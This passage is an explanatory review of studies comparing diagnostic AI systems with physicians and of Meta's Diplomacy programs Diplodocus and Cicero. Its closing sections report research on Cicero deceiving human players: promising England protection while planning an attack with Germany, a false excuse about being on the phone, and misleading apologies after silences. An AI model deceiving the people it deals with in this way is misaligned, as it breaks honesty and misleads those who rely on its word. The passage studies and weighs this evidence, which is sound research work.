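Published cases may be in a model's training data, so Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's accuracy on cases from before and after its training cut-off. The model got 79.8 per cent of the earlier cases right and 73.5 per cent of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). The percentages imply only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a real drop of as much as 20 points. Memorised cases may have raised the score a little, but they can't explain most of it.

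The objection that a teaching case has a findable answer is harder to dismiss. Editors choose cases whose clues point to an instructive diagnosis, and a model can exploit this without remembering any of the cases. Suppose a pattern of symptoms is 50 times as common in people with a certain rare disease as in other patients. If a third of the journal's patients with similar complaints have the disease, a patient with the pattern has a 96 per cent chance of having it. In a clinic where one patient in 10,000 has the disease, the chance is only 0.5 per cent. A system that treated the clinic's patients like the journal's would send many of them for needless biopsies, and this error would not lower its score on teaching cases.

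The second experiment suggests that documenting clinical reasoning and identifying dangerous diagnoses are partly separate skills. On 20 virtual patients from a teaching course, physicians graded how well each answer documented its clinical reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, while senior physicians did so on 28 of 80. But the model was not significantly better than they were at listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those that could seriously harm a patient if overlooked. Part of the documentation gap may exist because busy doctors, unlike models, have reason to keep their notes short.

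The gap was also wide in the management experiment. It used five vignettes based on real patients, with questions about what to do next and a marking scheme that 25 experts had agreed on. The model's median score was 89 per cent, against 42 for GPT-4 and 34 for physicians with their usual references. The sample was small and the scores measured agreement with experts, so the result doesn't show that patients would have done better on the model's plans. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also describes a test of 31 models on 100 actual consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2 per cent of those cases.

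The other two experiments were less decisive. One used six diagnostic cases that researchers have kept unpublished so that no model could have memorised them. The model scored 97 per cent and physicians 74, but with so few cases the estimated difference of 20 points had a confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. In the other, the model and 553 clinicians estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. The model did about as well as GPT-4, and it clearly beat the clinicians on one question, about blocked blood flow to the heart. The clinicians' estimates varied far more than the model's, which matters because a patient usually gets one clinician's estimate, not the average of several hundred.

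### Asking questions, ordering tests and counting the cost

In those experiments, somebody had already collected the relevant facts. In practice, doctors have to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and a bad early choice can keep them from ever seeing the information they need.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this skill that Microsoft built by turning 304 of the same journal's cases into interactive puzzles. The player starts with two or three sentences about the patient and may then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case but reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because in trials players could tell from the reply "not available"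 that they were on the wrong track. A second model, the Judge, marks the final diagnosis as correct if a doctor acting on it would treat the patient in largely the same way as with the published diagnosis. Each round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and test prices come from an American health system's list.

The automated Gatekeeper knows the diagnosis and could give it away, so physicians reviewed 508 of its replies. They concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. They also graded 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the Judge on five, usually because they thought it was too strict.

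Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, is a scaffold that makes one language model act as a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" lists the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. "Dr. Stewardship" suggests cheaper tests when they would be just as informative and vetoes expensive ones that would add little. "Dr. Checklist" checks for invalid test names and contradictions. After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives its diagnosis. In some versions, it sees the estimated cost of its tests before they are run and can cancel them.

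In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model on its own suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital in its first round and asked about sanitiser. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, and a test confirmed this. The total cost was $795.

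| Player in the 2025 study | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, one of the cheaper settings | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The role-playing improved accuracy less than the publicity suggests. Adding a single panel to o3 cut costs a lot but did not significantly improve its accuracy, so most of the lead over physicians came from the underlying model. Weaker models gained more from the panel.

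Memorisation probably does not explain these results. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases until they had finished designing the system. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and the models tended to do slightly better on them than on the full set.

The comparison with physicians was less fair. The 21 doctors attempted only those 56 cases and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models or any other outside source of medical information, because the original articles are online. The researchers acknowledge that doctors normally look things up and consult colleagues.

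The version published in Science in October 2026 also tested doctors who had references. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of the very hard cases, against 36 per cent for physicians who could use references. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, says that these doctors had textbooks and internet search, and that doctors without them scored 22 per cent. References therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap between doctors without them and MAI-DxO. The Science version also compared MAI-DxO with plain GPT-5. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese feature article, describes a patient with weak legs, frequent falls, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 investigated nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's past stomach surgery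 and a diet with little fruit, tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy.

The remaining problem is that the doctors were generalists. In the 2025 study, 17 of the 21 worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. The doctors in the new study were internists and general practitioners, and the Korean report cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard. Nori and colleagues had raised the same issue in 2025, saying it was unrealistic to expect one doctor to master such a range of diseases. Comparing a model with generalists shows how much it could help a doctor who has no specialist to call, but not whether it would beat the specialists who would eventually see the patient.

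On more typical emergency cases, which should suit generalists better, Microsoft AI reports 80 per cent for MAI-DxO and 47 per cent for physicians. That gap is 33 points, compared with 47 on the very hard teaching cases, so the difficulty of those cases probably exaggerated the system's lead. Both tests were simulations, and they did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes notes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft is now starting a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

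### Emergency patients from the hospital's own files

For their sixth experiment, Brodeur and colleagues randomly chose 76 emergency patients from the same hospital and took the unedited text of their health records as it stood at three points in each patient's stay. The full o1 model and two senior internal medicine physicians each gave up to five possible diagnoses at every point. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source. When asked whether a list came from a human or a model, they nearly always said they couldn't tell.

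| Stage | o1 exactly right or very close | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage the model was right about 51 patients, and the two physicians were right about 42 and 38. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission, where the model was ahead of the better physician by two patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one success, in which the model suspected that a patient's history of lupus had led to inflammation of the heart. The size of the model's lead is uncertain because the comparison included only two physicians, and the lead depends heavily on which of them is chosen. The graders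 gave the same score only 54 per cent of the time, though the researchers describe this as moderate agreement on a five-point scale.

The objection about training data does not apply to this experiment, because the hospital's records are private. The objection about teaching cases largely does not apply either, since nobody selected these patients for their instructive diagnoses or rewrote their notes to make the clues stand out. The physicians were also doing something closer to their usual work than the generalists who attempted Microsoft's hardest cases. Internists diagnose patients on medical wards every day, although emergency staff would normally handle triage.

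But the experiment provides little evidence about patients with nothing seriously wrong. All 76 seem to have been admitted to a ward or intensive care, whereas many people who come to an emergency department go home the same day. The researchers add that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about how urgent the case is, where to send the patient and what to do immediately.

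The comparison also doesn't answer the objection that text leaves out the examination. The model and the two physicians all worked from notes, so none of them could see how ill a patient looked or hear how the patient was breathing. The notes also contained other people's observations, including, by the second stage, what an emergency doctor had found and thought worth writing down. A model can't use such findings until someone has examined the patient.

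HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues found language models accurate at the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possibilities beforehand. This is compatible with o1's large lead over physicians at triage in the emergency study. The model was also least accurate at triage, when it had the least information, but the physicians were even less accurate.

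A larger simulation had similar results. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a study by Ferber and colleagues in which models correctly diagnosed 87.8 per cent of 311 recorded emergency cases and ten physicians diagnosed 78.1 per cent. The models also requested 53.5 per cent of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3 per cent for the physicians. The cases covered only eight diagnoses, and a program generated the patients' side of the conversation from their discharge summaries. Because those summaries were written after the diagnosis, they may well present the symptoms more clearly than the patients did on arrival.

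### Consultations with actors and patients

Google built AMIE to take a patient's history itself rather than work from written notes. Its researchers mostly test it on professional actors, who play patients from a script with a known diagnosis, as in a medical school exam. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that in the first large trial, AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 78 per cent of 159 scenarios, compared with 66 per cent for 20 primary care doctors. But everyone communicated by text chat, which the doctors weren't used to. In a later trial, patients could also send skin photographs, heart tracings and documents. The right diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 80 per cent of cases and among the doctors' top three in 68 per cent.

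The newest version works over video, which makes the comparison fairer to the doctors and allows a limited examination. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides the work among three agents. One talks to the patient and looks at only the last five seconds of video so that it can reply quickly. A second watches longer stretches and records signs such as a cough. The third updates the list of diagnoses and decides what to ask or examine next. For example, it might have the patient hold out both arms to see whether one drifts, a sign of weakness that can follow a stroke.

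Nagda and colleagues compared AMIE with ten primary care doctors, who also consulted by video, across 100 scenarios. Evaluators rated AMIE at least as good as the doctors at taking a history, making a diagnosis, planning care and examining the patient. The actors playing patients preferred the doctors for rapport, even though the doctors had to keep their cameras off. In some scenarios the patient had no disease, which is never true of the journal cases.

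Video only partly resolves the objection about examination. AMIE still had trouble with precise anatomy, subtle emotions and fast movements. An actor can wince or let an arm drift, but can't simulate an enlarged liver or a heart murmur. Nobody can feel a patient's abdomen over a video call. The actors also knew which signs they were meant to show, while real patients may forget a symptom or describe it badly.

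*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier, text-only version with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. They chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a physician watched. Google's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in The Lancet in October. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. They corrected or added to at most six conversations, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Google's parent company paid for the study.

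For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, three physicians reviewed the medical records eight weeks later to settle on a final diagnosis. AMIE had put it first in 56 per cent of cases, in its top three in 75 per cent and in its list of up to seven in 90 per cent. The 56 per cent figure is well below the 78 per cent from AMIE's first large trial with actors, but the patients and the versions of the system were different, so it's hard to know how much of the drop comes from dealing with real people.

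Blinded evaluators found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists of diagnoses and the clinic doctors', even though the doctors could examine the patients and AMIE could not. The evaluators rated the doctors' plans for tests and treatment as more practical and cost-effective. However, the doctors had AMIE's list before the appointment, and most of those who returned a survey had had the chance to read it. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgment. In those cases, a doctor persuaded by AMIE's suggestion could have recorded it as the final diagnosis.

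## Diplomacy: planning added to imitation of human play

In the board game Diplomacy, players often gain by lying, yet they can hardly win without cooperating. In 2022 researchers at Meta AI reported two programs that play it about as well as strong human players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, which plays a version without messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which negotiates in English. Both programs start by imitating human play and add planning. Tests with parts removed give some idea of how much each part contributes.

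### How the game works

Seven players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of Europe. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre. Capturing more centres allows a player to build more units. A player who controls 18 centres, a majority, wins outright.

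On each turn, every player writes an order for each unit, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. Fleets can also carry armies across water. When two units compete for a region, the one with more support usually gets it. If their support is equal, usually neither moves, so a player without allies makes little progress.

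Before writing orders, players talk privately in pairs, and nothing they promise is binding. If Germany offers to support a French army into Belgium, France doesn't find out whether Germany meant it until the orders take effect, when the French army is already committed.

Most games end without an outright winner. Meta's researchers generally scored these games by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of all the squares. If one player has 10 centres and three others have 8 each, the leader scores 100 ÷ (100 + 3 × 64), or 34 per cent, and the others score 22 per cent each. The seven scores add to 100 per cent, so the average score is one seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

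Players learn quickly whether an ally kept a promise, but it is much harder to learn whether the alliance was a good idea, because so many other decisions affect the final score. The supplement to the Cicero paper calls the final result an "extremely noisy" guide to the value of a mid-game position. Diplomacy is therefore a wicked domain for judgments about alliances, although its rules are as fixed as those of chess.

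### Why self-play fails with people

Since cloned players are weak at Diplomacy, the obvious alternative is self-play, in which a program learns from games against copies of itself. Self-play produced superhuman chess and Go programs without learning from any human games. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, enough self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

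That guarantee doesn't hold when players need to cooperate. Players can cooperate through many different conventions, and if a program trains without people, nothing steers it toward the ones people use. For example, if copies of a program developed a language to communicate with one another, it would almost certainly not be English.

The same problem arises when players cannot exchange messages, as *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) found with DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play, starting from random moves. On each turn, DORA samples plausible orders for every player and looks one turn ahead. A value function, a network that estimates each player's final score from a given position, rates the resulting positions. DORA then computes an approximate equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. The results of these calculations become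 training data for the next round of games.

DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, programs based on human data did extremely badly when they played alone against six copies of DORA. But DORA also did badly alone against six human-like programs, so skill alone doesn't explain these results. Even two equally well-trained self-play programs can each look very weak when playing among copies of the other.

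People who play without messages still communicate through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit to offer an alliance. An expert who reviewed DORA's games thought it misjudged what people would do and did not allow for vindictiveness. In one game, DORA played Turkey and repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DNVI through self-play, starting from a copy of human play. Its play still drifted further from human play as training went on.

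### How piKL combines imitation and planning

The method that Jacob and colleagues developed, called piKL, keeps the copy of human play in the calculation throughout. An imitation network supplies the anchor policy τ, which gives the probability that a human would choose each action in the current position. An action here means a full set of orders for one player's units. piKL then looks for a policy π, another set of probabilities, that maximises

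expected value of π − λ × D(π‖τ)

D(π‖τ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions *a* of π(*a*) × ln(π(*a*) ÷ τ(*a*)). It is zero when the two policies match, and it grows as π favours actions that people rarely choose. λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human habits, from no penalty at zero to one so large that the program copies people.

To choose its orders, the program samples up to 30 of the most likely actions for each player from the imitation network. It then estimates each action's average value, *Q*, against what the other players seem likely to do. It shifts each player's policy towards actions with high values, subject to the penalty for departing from the imitation policy. Because each player's best action depends on what the others do, the program repeats the calculation many times and averages the policies. The averages approach an equilibrium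 in which each player does as well as possible, given the others' policies and the penalty.

In the simplest version, the probability of choosing an action in each round is proportional to

τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) ÷ λ)

Suppose a player has two options. People make the usual move 90 per cent of the time (τ = 0.9), and its expected score is 0.2. They make the rare move 10 per cent of the time (τ = 0.1), but its expected score is 0.3. The anchor policy's odds on the rare move are 1 to 9, or 0.111. piKL multiplies these odds by exp(0.1 ÷ λ), where 0.1 is the difference between the two expected scores.

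| λ | Odds multiplied by | New odds on the rare move | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 | 0.123 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.718 | 0.302 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 2,447 | over 99.9% |

At λ = 0.1, always choosing the rare move would carry a penalty of 0.1 × ln(1 ÷ 0.1) = 0.23, more than the 0.1 it gains over the usual move. At λ = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.023, so the gain outweighs it.

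The same formula also serves as a rough model of other people, in which they mostly follow habit but become more likely to find an unusual move as its advantage grows. Jacob and colleagues tested it on Diplomacy without messages, using networks trained on human games. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much as imitation against six cloned players. With λ at 0.001, which gives only a slight pull towards human habits, it scored higher and predicted people better than planning with no anchor.

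### Diplodocus against people

Diplodocus extends piKL in two ways. It uses a range of λ values to predict the other players, since some people follow habit more than others. Its own λ is only 0.0001 after the first turn, so it chooses moves almost entirely for their expected value while expecting others to be more conventional. It also uses this planning method during self-play, so its value function learns what positions are worth when everyone plays like a somewhat improved human.

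Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, which differed in the range of λ used in training. They first tested both against a fixed pool of programs, then organised a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Four programs played 50 games each, each time against six people. The people knew that one player was a program, but not which one. To discourage collusion, the researchers paid them by the hour rather than for results.

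| Program | How it learned | Average score in the pool of programs | Average score against people | Elo rank among regular players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a human anchor | 28% | 27% ± 4 | 1st |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a wider range of λ | 29% | 26% ± 4 | 3rd |
| BRBot | Play against clones of humans | 18% | 23% ± 4 | 6th |
| DNVI | Self-play starting from a human copy | 15% | not tested | |
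| HedgeBot | Human games only, with planning | 14% | not tested | |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% ± 3 | 32nd |

The Elo ratings adjust for the strength of the opponents and for which country each player had. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human and machine, who played at least five games. Two people had higher average scores than Diplodocus, but one played only two games and the other played a single game.

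The standard errors, shown as ± figures, are large. As Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues caution, the tournament doesn't conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even better than BRBot. One person averaged 22 per cent over 57 games, and chance could easily explain the 5-point gap between that player and Diplodocus-High. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA, which is nearly three standard errors. DORA scored close to par against people, though its play in the two-player game had been superhuman.

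The pool results are more precise and suggest that the anchor is needed throughout self-play. DNVI started from human play but had no anchor, and it scored about half as much as Diplodocus. But nearly every program in the pool relied on human data, so the test favoured programs suited to human-like opponents.

Three expert players also assessed the tournament games without knowing which program had played in each. All three named one of the Diplodocus versions as the strongest, but one expert called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". They had seen different games, which may explain part of the disagreement, but expert opinion still seems to be an unreliable measure of skill here.

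Diplodocus played human strategies with fewer mistakes and also tried unusual ones, according to an expert player's account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). As Germany, traditionally a land power, it once relied mainly on fleets. In another game it moved early into one of Austria's home centres, which players often treat as an act of war, and it finished in an extremely strong position. A model that only imitated human play would seldom try either, so these ideas probably came from planning and self-play. The player later used some of Diplodocus's ideas in his own games.

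### Cicero's language model and planner

Cicero's messages come from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues took a model already trained on internet text and trained it further on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 online games.

To give the planner control over the messages, the researchers labelled each message in the training data with the moves that its sender and recipient would probably make if their conversation ended there. A separate model produced these labels. Because players lie, the researchers trained that model without the 5 per cent of turns that looked most deceptive. During a game, the planner supplies the moves and the language model writes a message to match. For example, if Cicero is playing England and plans to land an army in Belgium with French help, the language model writes to France to request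 support.

Two experts on the team rated messages for 126 positions without knowing which version of the model had written them. They judged 93 per cent of the messages from the version given the plan to be consistent with it, compared with 76 per cent from a version that saw only the conversation. They rated 37 per cent of the first version's messages as high quality, compared with 21 per cent of the second's.

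The planner is a version of piKL whose anchor policy depends on the conversation as well as the board. It recalculates whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. Cicero's conversation with each player is private, so the planner predicts each player's moves separately, using only what that player could know. It then combines the predictions, allowing for deals the others may have made among themselves, and looks for the move with the highest expected score, with a small penalty for moves that don't fit what Cicero has already told other players.

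In one position, Cicero was playing France and had offered England a truce. Its next move depended on England's reply. If England agreed, the planner estimated an 85 per cent chance that England would withdraw, and Cicero pulled back its own fleet. If England refused, Cicero attacked. If England agreed only on condition that France also moved its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies in place, because the planner estimated that moving them would leave France too exposed.

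Without planning, the imitation model is easy to fool. In an example from the supplement, the model, playing England, put a 94 per cent probability on shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model's probability for Belgium rose to 85 per cent. In human games, players probably send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model treats the thanks as a sign that one exists. Planning removes this weakness because it also requires the move to Belgium to have a good expected score.

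Cicero discards much of what its language model writes. Sixteen classifiers screen messages for nonsense, and in the league games they rejected 53 per cent of those they checked. Other filters remove messages that contradict the plan or that would lower Cicero's expected score, for instance by warning a neighbour of an attack. Imitation was also a poor guide to how often Cicero should write, because the top 5 per cent of players sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player. The researchers therefore added rules that made Cicero write more often than a typical human.

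### Forty games in an online league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know until the study was over that they were playing a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent. The scores in each game add up to 100 per cent, so the other six players averaged 12.4 per cent.

Cicero finished in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. It came fourth of 46 in the supplement's list of scores. One of the three people above it had averaged 35 per cent over 11 games. Cicero came second among the 19 participants who had played at least five games.

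The paper gives no margin of error for Cicero's average. If its scores varied as much as those of Diplodocus, the standard error would be about 4.5 points, which would still put Cicero well above average but leave its exact rank among the best players uncertain. The league also allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues expect slower games to be harder for Cicero because players negotiate in more detail. The planner accounts for a message's effect on the current turn but not on a relationship over the rest of the game.

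### What happened when the researchers removed parts

In the supplement's simulated games, one program played against six copies of another, with 280 games for each pairing. The imitation agent in these tests copies human moves and messages without planning. If the two programs were equally strong, the single copy would again be expected to score 14.3 per cent.

| Single player | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
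|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero with a value function trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero without messages, sent or read | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero without planned moves to guide its messages, and without filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent sending about four times as many messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |

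Cicero scored slightly higher against the imitation agents when its messages had no plan behind them and no filters. Without filters, it sent more messages, and against these opponents the number of messages mattered far more than their content. The imitation agents had learned from human games that frequent friendly messages tend to come with friendly behaviour, so any program could make them friendlier by sending many messages. This had almost no effect when the opponents were six copies of Cicero. The simulated games are therefore a poor test of message quality, and they don't show whether Cicero's messages helped it win against people.

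Cicero's value function estimates how much a position is worth. Meta's researchers had only about 100,000 results of human games, too few to learn this reliably for mid-game positions. Self-play anchored to human play supplied many more. When the researchers replaced the self-play value function with one trained only on human games, Cicero's score fell by about six points against both kinds of opponent.

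Which value function works better also depends on whether the players coordinate. Cicero's was trained on the assumption that they do so in private. In a separate test against six imitation agents that did coordinate, a program using Cicero's value function scored 55 per cent, while one using a value function from the Diplodocus method scored 47 per cent. Among programs that acted independently, the Diplodocus method scored 26 per cent and Cicero's 22 per cent.

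### How much came from imitation and how much from planning

Cicero learned its English, and how people respond to offers and threats, by imitating people. Imitation also gave Cicero and Diplodocus sensible moves to consider. The best measure of how much it helps against human opponents is the gap in score between Diplodocus, which used human data, and DORA, which used similar lookahead and self-play without it. Human data roughly doubled the score, though the margins of error leave the exact ratio uncertain.

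The games against six Ciceros are better evidence about planning, because writing more messages made little difference there. The imitation agent scored 4.5 per cent. Cicero with planning and a value function trained on human games scored 8.2 per cent, and the self-play value function raised this to 14.3. Against six imitation agents, the same three versions scored 14.3, 25.8 and 32.0 per cent, so most of the gain there came before the self-play value function was added. A planner can probably exploit an imitation agent's blunders with rough value estimates but needs better ones against opponents that also plan. Some of the gain against the imitation agents may also come from differences in how much the programs wrote.

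Cicero's success is weak evidence that a language model acquires strategic judgment by predicting text, because its designers deliberately gave most of the strategy to the planner. The programs are better evidence that a system can learn to deal with people by copying their habits and then testing its choices in simulated games. Self-play could supply many such games because Diplomacy has exact rules and a final score, which real negotiations lack.

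## What Cicero's messages achieved, and how general-purpose models play strategic games

Cicero did well in its online league, but it could have done so through good moves alone, so its results don't show that people did what it asked. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran new games and recorded players' plans before any talk, to check whether talking changed those plans.

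### Persuasion and promises in 24 games

The researchers recruited people from Diplomacy forums and told them they would face a program. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. Across all the games, people held 69 seats and Cicero held 99.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 59 per cent of the seats, so if everyone had been equally good, they would have won about 14 games, and 20 or more only about one time in a hundred. Cicero's lead in supply centres depended on the country. It finished with 7.9 on average as Austria, compared with 1.0 for people, but with 4.1 as Italy, compared with 3.9 for people.

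Before each round of negotiation, people entered the orders they planned to give, and the researchers took Cicero's plans from its logs. Software then translated each message into a formal description of the moves it mentioned. Suppose England suggests that Germany move to Sweden. If Germany's first plan didn't include that move but its final orders do, England has persuaded Germany. If Germany agrees to the move and then doesn't make it, Germany has broken a commitment.

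| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

The persuasion detector was fairly reliable. Experts agreed with 81 per cent of the cases it flagged, and it found 72 per cent of the cases they identified. The detector for broken commitments was less reliable. In a check of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39, of which only 20 were real, and it missed 8 others. In one false alarm, the player controlling Italy agreed to retreat from Serbia if another unit forced him out, and the software classified this as a promise to move to Serbia.

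Players' suspicions might explain why people were twice as persuasive as Cicero, though detection errors probably don't. Players knew that programs were in the game and may have ignored advice that seemed to come from one. The measure also excludes suggestions of moves that the other player already planned, which could lower the score of a program that proposes what it expects people to do. Cicero wrote nearly twice as many messages per seat as people did, so its lower success rate doesn't mean that it changed fewer orders overall.

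By the end of a game, players identified the programs with an average F-score of 0.81, up from 0.58 after the first turn. An F-score combines the share of accusations that are right with the share of programs caught, and a perfect score is 1. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can't pass as human among people who know that such programs exist. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because programs held so many seats that a player who accused every opponent would have scored about 0.8, if the researchers calculated the score in the usual way. People who had played against Cicero before did better than newcomers, but they may only have learned how many programs to expect.

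Players suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4 per cent of its messages to them, twice the rate for messages from other people, although it seems to have broken fewer commitments than people did. Players were poor at detecting lies, spotting five of the 45 that people said they had deliberately told one another. People lied in about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2 per cent of their messages to other people.

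### How much the content of messages mattered

In another 180 games, copies of Cicero played all seven countries, but only three could send messages. In a third of the games, those three wrote ordinary English. In another third, only messages about specific game actions got through, and in the rest the program replaced each message with a random one from an old game.

Messages about game actions, the best condition, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, a middling country, added 2.8 centres, or 14 times as much. That ratio is very imprecise, but even at the top of the interval, the choice of country mattered about three times as much as the messages.

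These games compared different kinds of messages. Cicero did worse without any messages in Meta's own simulations, so sending messages may help even if their content doesn't. The result may not hold for people, who can tell a sensible proposal from a random one. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned to test this by restricting Cicero's messages in games against people.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from about 4,000 online games between people. Players who used any of the eight more often tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The correlation was strongest for discussing specific moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). These correlations don't show that the messages caused the gains, because players who are doing well may have more allies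 to write to.

### Was Cicero honest?

Meta's researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" and said that it would never intentionally backstab an ally. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disagreed in *AI Deception* (2023) after reading its game transcripts. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't just have changed its mind, because it made the plan with Germany before it made the promise to England.

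They also found a falsehood unrelated to game strategy. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, gives a different account in *AI Finds A Way*. He says Cicero generally didn't lie about its plans. When it planned to attack someone, it drafted honest messages, its filters rejected them all as harmful to its position, and it sent nothing. On the next turn, it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time. This worked surprisingly well unless Cicero tried it repeatedly on the same person.

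The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Cicero's messages were supposed to match its plan when it sent them, but it could change the plan afterwards with little penalty and without telling anyone. Its filters checked messages against planned moves, so a false excuse could get through. Human players write such excuses, and a model trained on their messages could learn to write them without intending to deceive. Park and colleagues count behaviour as deception if it systematically creates false beliefs to pursue some other goal, whether or not the system has intentions. A silence followed by a false apology fits that definition, but Meta's promise covered only intentional betrayal.

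Park and colleagues were looking for deception in the transcripts, and the examples they found don't show how common it was. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments about particular moves, and their counts suggest that Cicero broke fewer than people did. But their software can't detect a false offer of alliance or a misleading silence. Cicero was probably more truthful than its opponents about its next move, but nobody has measured how it compares on larger betrayals.

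### What an expert player learned

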